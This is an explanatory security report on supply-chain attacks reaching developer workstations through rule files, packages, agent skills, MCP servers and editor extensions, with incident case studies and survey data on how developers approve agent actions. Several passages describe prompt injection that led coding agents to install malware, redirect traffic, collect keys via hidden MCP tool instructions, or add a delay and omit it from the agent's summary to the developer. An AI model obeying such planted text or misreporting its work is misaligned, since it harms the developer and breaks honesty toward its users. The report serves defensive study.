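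The success rates in news coverage of the case come from the company's laboratory tests. Codex obeyed the customer's file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. For Claude Code, the researchers had to write a different file, which redirected the agent's traffic to their own server and worked about half the time. The one attack outside the laboratory failed because the monitoring software blocked it. In the tests, Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later session in any project would start the attacker's program without needing the model's cooperation.

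Settings files often sit beside rule files and look much like them, but they can carry code directly. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a flaw that let Cursor run commands from a project's settings file without separate approval. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0.

### Packages and names that nobody owns yet

A package is ready-made code that a project depends on. Anyone with an account can publish one on npm or on PyPI, its equivalent for Python. Many packages can run code during installation, and the rest run when the project first uses them. The agent typically chooses a package by name and installs it with a command that shows the developer only the name, not the contents. Screening can come late. The function-color campaign lasted two years, and npm removed the package only after someone had exposed it.

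An installed package can also write text for the agent to read. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates this with a malicious library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created a rule file. The agent then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary for the developer. OpenAI replied that this does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package. That is right about access, because the attacker could already run code. But even though the agent had no internet access while it worked, its pull request would still have carried the attacker's change into the project, and a review of only the package's direct actions would miss that route.

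Agents also create an opening for attackers when they invent package names. A language model produces names because they are plausible, and some may not belong to any package. If no such package exists, the install command fails and does no harm. But an attacker who learns that models tend to produce a particular name can register it and publish malicious code under it, so that the same command installs the attacker's package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It suits a publish-only attacker because registering an unclaimed name requires no one's approval. The attacker does need the mistake to recur, since a name that one model produced once would attract almost nobody.

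How often this happens depends on the model, the programming language and the agent's habits. An agent that looks a package up in the registry before installing it will discard many invented names. A model that writes code without tools cannot make this check, so its error rate is a poor guide to the agent's. Teams can gather their own evidence by counting how often their agents try to install packages that do not exist, but this count will miss the dangerous cases, because the install no longer fails once an attacker has registered the name. The repository squatting described in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* exploits the same kind of mistake.

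Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes a related mistake that involved no language model. Several AI code editors recommended extensions whose names anyone could claim on Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions. One recommendation appeared when a developer opened a certain type of build file. Koi's researchers claimed some of the names and published empty extensions under them, with no icons and with descriptions identifying them as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them. The extensions did nothing, so most of these developers probably installed them because the editor recommended them. Developers may follow a coding agent's suggestions just as readily, although Koi did not test this.

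### Agent skills

A developer has to find and install a skill before using it. The agent then reads the skill's instructions when a task calls for them, and may run its scripts with the user's permissions. As Chen and colleagues point out, many skill runners insert the instructions as though the user had written them, so a stranger's text receives the user's authority.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of malicious skills. The researchers collected skills from two community registries that do not vet their listings, then narrowed them down in stages.

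| Stage | Skills remaining | Malicious skills that the stage could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl of two registries in January 2026 | 98,380 | Those in private repositories, official collections or direct sharing |
| Search for 14 suspicious patterns, using fixed rules and a language model | 4,287 | Those that match no pattern |
| Test in an isolated container with fake credentials, for up to 60 seconds | 762 | Those that wait, need a particular trigger or detect the container |
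| Separate review by two researchers | 157 | Those without enough evidence of intent |

The 157 confirmed cases are 0.16% of the total. In 115 of them, the researchers found features that nobody could infer from the skill's public description, which is the main thing a developer sees before installing it. Nearly half of these features were connections to undocumented network addresses. One skill copied a legitimate one almost exactly but added three lines that uploaded the user's files.

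The true number of malicious skills in the crawl is probably higher. The researchers rechecked a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that about 2% were attacks they had missed because the attacks took several sessions to unfold. If the same share holds across all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there are roughly 80 more attacks, about half the confirmed total. Much more uncertainty comes from the 93% of the sample that contained dormant triggers, which did not activate within the 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues do not say how many of those had a malicious purpose. If one in ten did, the total across all candidates would more than triple. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

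The count could also overstate the problem. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, each imitating a different brand. Without that campaign, 72 cases remain, or 0.07% of the crawl. The figures also cover listings rather than installations, so a skill that nobody downloaded counts as much as a popular one. They support the claim that criminals use this channel, but they don't measure how many developers were harmed.

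Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate in *MALSKILLS*, where they ran their own detector on 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of these, or 0.27% of the total. The two teams used different registries and methods, so the rise from 0.16% to 0.27% is not evidence of growth. The new figure is also a lower bound, because the reviewers looked only at skills that the detector had flagged. The registries had not yet confirmed the reports when the paper appeared, whereas they had removed all 157 skills from the earlier study.

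### Why scanners miss attacks made only of instructions

Most scanners look for traces of harmful code, such as disguised data, access to credential files or a connection to an unfamiliar server. An attack written in plain English may leave none of these. Liu and colleagues found a skill that instructed the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address and not mention it. Sending email to several recipients is ordinary, so only the meaning of the instruction shows that something is wrong.

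Chen and colleagues measured this blind spot with attacks they wrote themselves. Their scanner caught 93% of the skills that stole data through code, but only 5 of 12 that relied on planted instructions, and it caught those five because they included blocks of code. It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files with standard deletion functions, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same functions. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but the explanation doesn't depend on them. Making the scanner more sensitive would also raise more false alarms. When the researchers ran it on 138,133 real skills, the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

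A language model is a natural second reviewer because it can judge what an instruction means. But it has to read the attacker's text to do so, and Wang and colleagues warn that planted instructions or a harmless-sounding description can mislead it too. They also show how an attacker can spread the evidence across several files. In their example, the instructions ask for a diagnostic report, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the result. Each file looks reasonable to a scanner that checks it alone. Running the skill in a test environment helps with scripts, but an instruction takes effect only when an agent follows it during a suitable task, which a short test may never include.

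Some registries screen the skills they host. ClawHub, which serves the OpenClaw agent, uses both the commercial malware service VirusTotal and its own scanner. But even a perfect scan of one skill would not cover its dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced the dependencies of 1.43 million skills and found that many rely on packages, MCP servers and other skills, which have their own dependencies. Of the npm packages that skills depended on, 72% came in through another skill, so a developer who read only the first skill's files would not see them. A skill's name is also little help in identifying it, because 59% of the skills shared a name with at least one other.

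The registries that Liu and colleagues studied mainly index public repositories, so delisting a skill may not delete it from its repository. Other people may also have copied it already. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill in an unrelated collection.

### MCP servers

An MCP server can run on the developer's workstation or on someone else's machine. A local server is a program with the user's permissions, so it can do harm without the model's help. A remote server can send the agent only text, in the form of tool descriptions and replies, and it depends on the model to act on them. Its operator can change that text at any time after the developer approves the connection. Fu and colleagues found planted text most effective as a live reply to the agent's own action, and the operator of a remote server can send such replies.

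Developers normally add an MCP server deliberately, but a project file or a skill can also introduce one. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish report on research by the security company Check Point, describes a project file that could start a malicious MCP server in Claude Code before the developer saw any warning. The vendor has since fixed the flaw. One of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious included a configuration file for a server connected to the attacker's workspace, so a developer who installed the skill also received the connection.

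Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 MCP servers it examined, according to ETN. That total counts carelessly built servers as well as malicious ones, and an attacker would still have to find and exploit the carelessly built ones. The 40% therefore measures something different from the 0.16% of skills that two researchers judged intentionally malicious.

### Editor extensions

An extension adds features to the code editor. Its code typically runs when the editor starts or when the developer opens the relevant panel, and no language model has to approve it. Anyone with a publisher account can publish an extension. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that it would scan extensions automatically at publication.

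An attacker with only an Open VSX account had already stolen cryptocurrency from a developer. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the developer, who used Cursor, installed an imitation of a well-known Open VSX extension for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The imitation had none of the original's features but installed software that steals passwords and wallet data, and the developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

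For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served an altered version of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that Cursor attributed the incident to its own marketplace and said at most 5,000 users were affected. The attacker had inserted 66 lines ahead of the genuine code. When the extension loaded, these lines added the attacker's key to the user's list of permitted remote logins, set the malicious program to restart by itself, and sent out details of the machine, including the names but not the values of settings that looked like credentials.

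Remote login failed on most Windows and macOS machines because enabling the necessary service requires administrator permissions, which the extension did not have. The separation of user and administrator rights gave only partial protection, because the other steps worked with ordinary permissions and left scripts that could survive the extension's removal. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that Cursor removed the malicious version, shut the marketplace down and rebuilt it.

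The extension carried the name of a coding agent, but the attack did not rely on prompt injection, so a model that refused every planted instruction would not have stopped it. The attacker also doesn't fit the narrow sense of "publish-only", because they got malicious code into another company's listing, whereas the thief with the imitation Solidity extension published under a name of their own. Screening elsewhere would probably not have helped. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own extension marketplace or on npm, so the genuine extension could have passed every check there while Cursor served a different one.

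The case also does not fit the order of the table. Installing an extension takes more effort than opening a web page, but a developer who had installed this one months earlier and left automatic updates on could have received the malicious version without doing anything. Turning off automatic updates would have protected that developer on 29 October, but it would also have delayed any security fixes for the extensions.

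## Why developer workstations are attractive targets

Code that arrives through any of these channels runs under the developer's account, as the altered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace did. The value of the attack depends on what that account can read and which other systems accept its credentials, and a developer's account usually gives access to much more than the laptop.

### What the account can reach

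Thieves who target a workstation mostly want credentials, such as tokens and SSH keys. A token is a long string of characters that a program uses instead of a password. An SSH key is a file its owner uses to log in to remote machines and code-hosting sites.

| Item | What a thief can do with it | What may limit the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Sell it, study it for security flaws, or search it for passwords | The laptop holds only the projects that the developer has downloaded |
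| SSH keys | Log in to servers; copy or change code on hosting sites | A passphrase on the key; servers that accept only the company's network |
| Code-hosting tokens | Copy private repositories, change code, start automated builds | The permissions that the token carries |
| Cloud credentials | Read stored data, run machines at the victim's expense, shut down a service | The account's permissions; an expiry time |
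| Package-publishing tokens | Release malicious versions to everyone who uses a package | A second check at publication |
| Logged-in sessions | Act as the developer on a website without a password | An expiry time; sites that tie a session to one device |
| AI service keys | Use language models at the victim's expense | Spending limits |

Tokens and sessions are especially convenient for an attacker because the developer has already passed the login checks. A site that requires a password and a phone code at login may accept the resulting token for weeks without requiring either again.

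A thief who takes only source code may also gain access to servers and cloud accounts, because code often contains passwords, keys or tokens. In August 2025, attackers made thousands of private repositories public. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for exposed credentials, counted 10,767 of these repositories and found at least one credential in 2,399 of them (22%). Of the 82,901 credentials it found, 11,168 still worked.

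Malware now also looks for AI keys. A campaign in February 2026 searched for keys to nine model providers, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack*. In May, the security company StepSecurity found that a malicious editor extension collected Claude Code's settings file, which can reveal the commands the agent runs without asking.

heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket told victims of the attack to replace their npm tokens first, then their GitHub tokens, then their cloud credentials. This order makes sense because a stolen npm token endangers everyone who installs the owner's packages, while a stolen cloud key mainly endangers its owner.

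### Why ordinary permissions are enough

Malware running under a developer's account can usually read whatever the developer's own tools can. For example, in May 2026 attackers broke into Nx, a company that makes a toolkit for building software projects. They took a token belonging to gh, GitHub's command-line tool, from a contributor's machine (Hsu, 2026, *Postmortem*). Any program running as that user could have opened the file where gh stores the token, run gh to print it, or searched the memory of a running gh process. Nx does not know which method the malware used, but none requires an administrator password.

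A password manager protects its contents only while it is locked. The malware that the attackers later distributed could also steal the contents of 1Password if the developer had an open session in its command-line tool. Disk encryption does not stop such malware either, because the system decrypts files for any program the logged-in user runs.

Administrator permissions would have given the attackers more control. On Linux, the malware tried to change the file that determines who can act as an administrator, which an ordinary account normally cannot edit. Even if that failed, the credentials would have been exposed. On macOS, the malware could restart with the computer without administrator permissions, by adding itself to the user's own list of start-up programs.

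### The Nx packages of August 2025

Nx had already had a larger incident on 26 August 2025, when an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that a script ran after installation and collected cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. The script then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. The attack's name, s1ngularity, comes from the title of those repositories.

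Wiz, a cloud security company, thinks the attacker put the stolen data in a public repository, even though anyone could read it there, because this left no rented server for investigators to trace.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* follows the damage over the next week. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and researchers verified over 2,000 of these secrets as distinct and genuine. The attacker then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These belonged to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organisations. From 31 August, two compromised accounts were used to publish over 500 more repositories, all from a single organisation. GitGuardian's total of 10,767 is well above Wiz's. Both companies were counting while GitHub removed repositories, so neither figure is likely to be exact.

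Many of the stolen credentials still worked after the malicious packages were removed. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were valid more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories that displayed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. When Wiz published its analysis, nearly 100 of the leaked npm tokens (over 40%) were still valid, and an attacker could have used any of them to start another attack of the same kind.

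When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations about the theft, the vast majority said they had not heard of it. The stolen data was often in employees' own GitHub accounts, which company logs do not cover. An attacker who takes company credentials from a workstation may therefore have days to use them.

### From one laptop to GitHub's internal code

The May 2026 case began outside Nx, with TanStack, a group of widely used libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker exploited the project's unsafe handling of pull requests, contaminated a cache used by its automated builds, and extracted a publishing token during a build. Anyone with a free account can open a pull request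 on a public project, so a publish-only attacker could have started this attack.

The malicious TanStack releases came through the project's real publishing system with valid proof of origin, and users could not tell them from genuine ones. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs among the companies affected.

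About 77 minutes after publication, an Nx contributor installed one of these versions while working on a project unrelated to the company. The project had a rule against installing packages less than a week old, but its package manager was too old to support the rule and ignored it without warning. Within a minute, someone used the contributor's stolen GitHub token to add a malicious change to an Nx repository. The change created an automated job to extract the organisation's secrets, and the intruder deleted the records of other jobs. The activity was visible in Nx's audit log for days, but nobody was monitoring the log.

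On 18 May, an attacker used a contributor's identity to publish version 18.95.0 of Nx Console, an extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The release passed Microsoft's automated checks. A maintainer received a routine email about it, realised that nobody had planned a release, and withdrew it.

Early reports differ from Hsu's later account in several details. The widely repeated figure of 11 minutes is the time between that email and the malicious version's withdrawal from Microsoft's marketplace, but the marketplace had registered the upload six minutes before the email. The malicious version was also available on Open VSX for about 36 minutes, although StepSecurity and The Hacker News reported that Open VSX was unaffected. It stayed up that long because Open VSX sends no such email and the maintainer did not think to check there until later.

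Explanations of the cause also vary. Nx's first advisory mentioned only a developer's machine and an earlier, unnamed security incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* blamed a "vulnerability" in the extension, but Hsu describes no flaw in the genuine code. He identifies four links in a chain: the TanStack compromise, the ignored rule about new packages, the readable token, and a publishing process that let one person release a new version alone. Removing any one link would have stopped the attack. The incident can accurately be traced to the contributor's workstation, but it did not begin there.

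Hsu's timeline does not show how the attacker triggered the malicious release, because the last logged use of the stolen token was just after midnight on 16 May, more than two days earlier. The attacker had also switched to different software on 15 May. Hsu suggests that the credentials may have been resold or that a second person may have become involved, though a change in the attacker's automation would also explain the switch.

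Nobody has established how many developers received the malicious version. Microsoft counted 28 installations, Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 network addresses, and Nx recorded about 6,000 activations. One developer can cause several activations by restarting the editor, and Microsoft's count may leave out automatic updates. The number of developers affected could be from a few dozen to several thousand.

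One of those developers worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) confirms that a malicious extension compromised an employee's device and that the attacker copied internal repositories. GitHub does not name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0, and Nx's chief executive has confirmed this. The figure of roughly 3,800 repositories comes from the attacker. GitHub calls it "directionally consistent" with its investigation, while the Canadian alert presents it as fact.

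As of late May, GitHub had found no evidence that the breach affected customer information stored outside its internal repositories, although some of those repositories contained excerpts from customer support conversations. GitHub also replaced the key it uses to sign updates for Enterprise Server, the version of its software that customers run themselves. It called this a precaution and said all the files it was hosting were valid. The confirmed downstream damage is therefore a large theft of private code, with no sign so far that GitHub's customers received malicious software.

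Even if Microsoft's count of 28 infected machines is right, the attack reached one of the most valuable workstations in the industry. A single machine can give an attacker access to thousands of repositories, so the number of infected machines is a poor measure of the harm.

### Packages that spread themselves

In both Nx cases, stolen credentials led to further thefts, but a person apparently directed much of the work. A worm, which is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, can automate this. An npm package can become a worm if its code searches each machine where it runs for publishing tokens, then uses them to release infected versions of the packages that the token's owner maintains. Other developers install those versions, and the process repeats. Developer workstations suit this method because people who install packages often publish their own.

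Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in 2025, drew wide attention to this kind of attack. AWS's *Defending against supply chain attacks like Chalk/Debug and the Shai-Hulud worm* explains that package registries appeal to attackers because compromising one package can automatically affect thousands of other systems. A worm spreads further because some of those systems then become sources of infected packages.

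Socket reported a successor in February 2026 and named it SANDWORM_MODE, after a label in its code. Two accounts had published 19 malicious packages on npm, many under misspelled names of popular packages or AI tools such as Claude Code. Help Net Security reports that the packages did what the originals did, so a developer who mistyped a name might not notice.

The malware worked in two stages. It collected tokens and cryptocurrency keys soon after installation, and sent the cryptocurrency keys out within seconds. On workstations, it then waited 48 to 96 hours before a deeper search of password managers, notes, messages and clipboard history. On build servers, which automatically test and package software, the deeper search started immediately.

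The difference in timing probably reflects how long each machine lasts. A build server may exist for only a few minutes, so delayed code would never run there. A laptop will normally still be in use two days later, when its owner is less likely to connect odd behaviour with a package installed earlier. A delay that long also outlasts many automated tests.

The second stage could spread by publishing packages, altering repositories through GitHub, or sending changes over SSH. It also added a rogue MCP server to the settings of several assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The Hacker News reports that this server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions for the assistant to copy the user's keys to a folder for later theft.

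Published accounts of SANDWORM_MODE describe its code in detail but do not report how many machines it infected or how many tokens it stole. Socket alerted npm, GitHub and Cloudflare, which removed the packages and the infrastructure behind them. The attackers had left some features switched off, including one that would erase the user's home folder. The accounts are good evidence of what attackers are building, but they give little indication of how much harm the code has done.

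### When a worm grows and when it dies out

Whether such an attack keeps growing depends on how many new publishers each compromised publisher leads to. If N developers install the infected packages, a share p of them have a usable publishing token, and a share u of those tokens work without a second check, the average number of new compromised publishers is:

R = N × p × u

Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 developers install a compromised publisher's packages, 2% of them have a usable token, and 20% of those tokens work without a second check. Then R = 500 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 2, so each compromised publisher leads to two more. Starting from one publisher, four rounds add 2, 4, 8 and 16, for a total of 31 compromised publishers.

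The attack tends to grow when R is above 1 and eventually dies out when R is below 1. If only 5% of tokens worked without a second check, R would be 0.5 and the expected total would be two publishers, including the original one (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). Removing infected packages quickly also lowers R. In the first example, R falls to 1 if each infected package is removed after 250 installations instead of 500.

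A worm can die out even if each compromised publisher leads to more than one other on average. If each of the 500 developers independently has a 0.4% chance of becoming a compromised publisher, the average is 2 (R = 2), but about 13.5% of compromised publishers lead to no others. A worm that starts with a single publisher then dies out about 20% of the time.

Real packages also differ widely in popularity. Suppose that one publisher in 100 has 50,000 users and the rest have none. The average is still 500 users and R is still 2, but 99% of compromised publishers don't spread the worm at all, and the remaining 1% each spread it to 200 more publishers. A worm's success may then depend largely on whether it reaches a popular maintainer early. The formula also assumes that no two publishers share users. In practice, many developers install the same packages, so growth slows as the worm runs out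 of new victims.

Figures from real attacks are rarely enough to calculate R. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, cites security companies' counts showing that the attack on 42 TanStack packages spread to at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI by the following day. But 65 of these belonged to one company, UiPath, and a single stolen credential may have been enough to infect them all. Estimating R would require knowing how many separate publishers the worm reached and in what order.

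### Who the attackers are

In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributed the compromises of four npm packages (typo-crypto, debug, chalk and axios) to one North Korean group, which other companies call Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff. The group's motive appears to be money. Axios alone has more than 100 million downloads a week, so one successful compromise could give the group access to thousands of organisations.

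Amazon has only medium confidence in this attribution, which is based on similar methods, reused code, and the servers that controlled the malware. Similar methods are weak evidence by themselves, because many attackers use scripts that run during installation, but shared code and servers are harder to explain as coincidence. The typo-crypto attack was small, and Amazon thinks it was probably a rehearsal.

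The group gained access to debug, chalk and axios by deceiving maintainers. Datadog Security Labs reports that the maintainer of debug and chalk received a phishing message from an address that imitated npm's support team. AWS describes more patient attackers who published something useful, maintained it for weeks or months, and added malicious code only after other projects depended on it. A long, respectable history therefore does not rule out a publish-only attacker.

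Amazon's attribution does not cover either Nx case. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the theft from GitHub, and Tom's Hardware reports that the group tried to sell the data for $50,000. Socket suspects TeamPCP of the TanStack attack too. If TeamPCP was responsible for both, it carried out the first and last attacks in the chain that ran through the Nx contributor's laptop, although the change of software on 15 May means someone else could have been involved in between. Wiz does not name the attacker behind the August 2025 packages.

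### Whether build servers and maintainers make better targets

An attacker may do better to start with a build server or a maintainer's password than with a workstation. A compromised build server can publish a popular package without anyone present, and a stolen password lets the attacker publish one without putting malware on the maintainer's laptop. Most of the attacks described here began in one of these two ways.

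| Case | Where the attacker gained publishing rights | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A vulnerable automated build | Published secrets of more than 1,700 users |
| debug and chalk, September 2025 | A deceived maintainer | Effects in about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, by Wiz's estimate |
| axios, March 2026 | A deceived maintainer | A malicious update to a library with over 100 million weekly downloads |
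| TanStack, May 2026 | An automated build | 84 malicious versions, one of which reached the Nx contributor |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | A contributor's workstation | The theft of about 3,800 internal GitHub repositories |

Only one of the five cases began with a workstation. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so the proportion means little by itself, but it is consistent with attackers' incentives. An attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible gains more from one popular project's build system than from one developer's laptop. SANDWORM_MODE also started its second stage immediately on build servers, which suggests its makers considered them worth attacking.

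A workstation accumulates credentials for years, often for several employers and personal projects, whereas a well-designed build server holds only the credentials its task requires and disappears when the task is done. The Nx contributor lost access to company repositories through a package installed for a project outside the company. The contributor used the same laptop for both projects, although their code was unconnected.

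The comparison also treats maintainers and workstations as more separate than they are. A maintainer's account is normally logged in on a workstation, where malware can steal the token without deceiving anyone. Defences against password phishing may not stop token theft, and vice versa.

Whether a workstation is the best target depends on what the attacker wants. Compromising a build system or a maintainer's account is a more direct way to distribute malicious code to millions of users. A workstation is at least as attractive to someone who wants private source code, cryptocurrency, or access to several organisations at once. The argument about maintainers matters much less for a company that publishes no packages, because its developers' laptops may be the main place where outside code runs alongside its credentials.

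### Attacks through a coding agent and thefts from one

The phrase "targets AI assistants", common in news reports about malware, can describe several quite different events. In the attack that Forever Security blocked, a rule file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious package. The agent was the entry point, since the attacker had no code running on the machine until the agent acted.

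The published accounts of the Nx and SANDWORM_MODE attacks do not describe attackers getting in through an agent. Hsu reports only that the contributor ran an install command. An agent running the same command would have produced the same result, and agents may well make such installations more common, but the malware did not depend on an agent. In the Nx Console attack, Claude Code was one more program with data worth stealing, and the malware copied its settings.

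The August 2025 attack used AI tools differently. Once the malware was running, it started any copy of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q it found, with approval prompts turned off where possible, and asked the tool to list files worth stealing. This worked badly. Wiz found that about half the victims had at least one of these tools, but many copies were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refused more often when the attacker presented the search as a security test. Default folder restrictions blocked almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

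The AI tools helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files that Wiz examined contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 verified secrets from the attack as a whole. Ordinary code that searched known locations stole most of the secrets. These results reflect the models and settings of August 2025. A newer agent might search more effectively or refuse more often, and the figures do not show which effect would be larger.

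SANDWORM_MODE combined ordinary malware with indirect prompt injection. The malware arrived as a normal package and installed an MCP server, which then sent instructions to the user's assistant. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) identifies this use of the assistant's own behaviour as the difference between this campaign and earlier ones. Deleting the package may not stop the attacker's instructions if the MCP server remains in the assistant's settings, so Socket told victims to check those settings as well as replace their credentials.

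## What developers notice and approve

A developer may be able to stop an attack that has to pass through a coding agent, because an agent that follows a planted instruction usually displays something, such as a command awaiting approval or the name of the file it is editing. A malicious package, by contrast, runs unseen. How much protection these displays give depends on what developers look at and how they respond.

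In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu and colleagues assume a careful developer who avoids phishing, knows about prompt injection, watches the agent's interface and refuses plainly malicious actions. This developer also wants to save time, so they delegate routine jobs and let the agent look up instructions online.

### What a careful developer adds to an attack result

A successful attack on a careful developer is more informative than one on a careless developer, because when real developers differ from the careful one assumed, the difference usually helps the attacker. Planted text that gets past someone who reads every request would probably also get past someone who reads none, but success against a careless developer doesn't show that the attack would work on a careful one.

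This reasoning holds only if a careful developer was a real obstacle to the attack. Liu and colleagues found that, with auto-approval off, their attack needed one to five approvals across nine combinations of agent and editor. In the agent Cline, only one of up to four approvals concerned the malicious instruction. The researchers argue that such a request would look normal. Their experiment shows that the software let the attack through, but they did not recruit developers to test whether anyone would notice the request.

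In a defence plan, by contrast, assuming that developers watch their agents can lead a company to overestimate its protection. It will count every approval prompt as a barrier, even if developers approve prompts without checking them. Some expert developers may also fail to spot phishing, as the maintainer of the npm packages debug and chalk did.

Discussions of "awareness" often merge three things: knowing that planted instructions are a risk, seeing a particular action before it happens, and being able to tell from the display that the action is harmful. A developer who has read about prompt injection may never see the harmful command, or may see it and not understand what it does. To stop an attack, a developer has to see the action in time and judge it correctly, and general knowledge helps only if it leads to both.

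### Knowing the risk

Liu and colleagues ran an online survey whose results do not fit well with their own assumptions. Of the 64 participants who used auto-approval, 49 (77%) understood the risks of letting an agent act by itself. Asked whether they would keep using auto-approval, 44 of these 49 answered "yes" or "maybe", often citing efficiency and convenience.

The answers support the assumption that developers know about the danger, at least in general terms. They count against the assumption that developers actively monitor the agent, because a large share of the sample used a setting that lets it act without their approval. However, some used this setting only for certain tasks, and a developer can watch the screen without approving each step.

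The survey is reported too loosely to support precise conclusions. Liu and colleagues give 124 participants in the main text and 112 in the appendix, without explaining the difference, so the 64 users of auto-approval make up either 52% or 57% of the sample. They also describe recruitment differently, through the developer community and academic forums in the main text but through internal professional networks and public forums in the appendix. Neither discrepancy affects the figure of 49 out of 64, but the sample is small and the 44 include people who were only considering carrying on.

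The survey's figures on delegation combine past behaviour with willingness, so they overstate how many participants had actually handed work to an agent. Participants rated their willingness to use an agent for a task from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning that they had already done so. High scores were common for setting up a development environment from a README (80%), changing a project's build files (74%) and changing editor settings (73%).

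Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether users who know of security and privacy problems are more cautious. They surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. When asked about security or privacy incidents, or concerning practices, involving agents, 147 of the 201 who answered (73%) knew of at least one. Of those 147, 70% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

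Heavier use could explain this gap, since people who use agents more may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. Wu and colleagues therefore adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high in the group that knew of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The interval is wide, but it excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference between the groups.

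The survey can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at one point in time and so can't show which came first. "Concerning practices" also included things like generated code with passwords written into it, which a developer with lax habits may be more likely to encounter. The result does rule out treating knowledge as evidence of careful approval, as a company might if it relied on a training course.

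Wu and colleagues also found that the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other respondents did. Respondents who were more concerned about risks were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to an agent, but none of 80 comparisons linked concern to greater use of safeguards.

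### Seeing the action

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always check its actions as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among less careful reviewers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

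Developers can return to changed code while reviewing it, but an approval request interrupts other work, and they have to predict what an action will do before it happens. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no systematic record to check later.

The share who often approved without close review varied by type of action:

- It was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.
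- It was lowest, at 21%, for reading secrets or other sensitive files.
- The other five types fell in between. They included destructive or privileged commands, access to personal or proprietary data, and changes to deployment or production settings.

The figure for all respondents, 64%, is higher than any of these because it counts everyone who often approved at least one type of action at a glance. A developer who does this only for web searches counts the same as one who does it for everything. Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance can also be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

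The order of the list suggests that developers guard what is obviously sensitive. This helps less than it might, because an installer can read keys even though a request to run it does not look like a request to read them. Developers check web access least, but it is how a publish-only attacker's text reaches the agent and one way for stolen data to leave.

These are self-reports about the previous month, and people may understate habits that sound careless. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They do not claim that the sample represents all developers, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. They cut 583 submissions to 203, largely by removing suspiciously fast responses. This was a sensible defence against bots and careless answers, but it may also have removed some real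 developers who tend to rush. The main results were in the same direction for both recruitment groups, though the link with awareness of incidents was less certain in the social media group.

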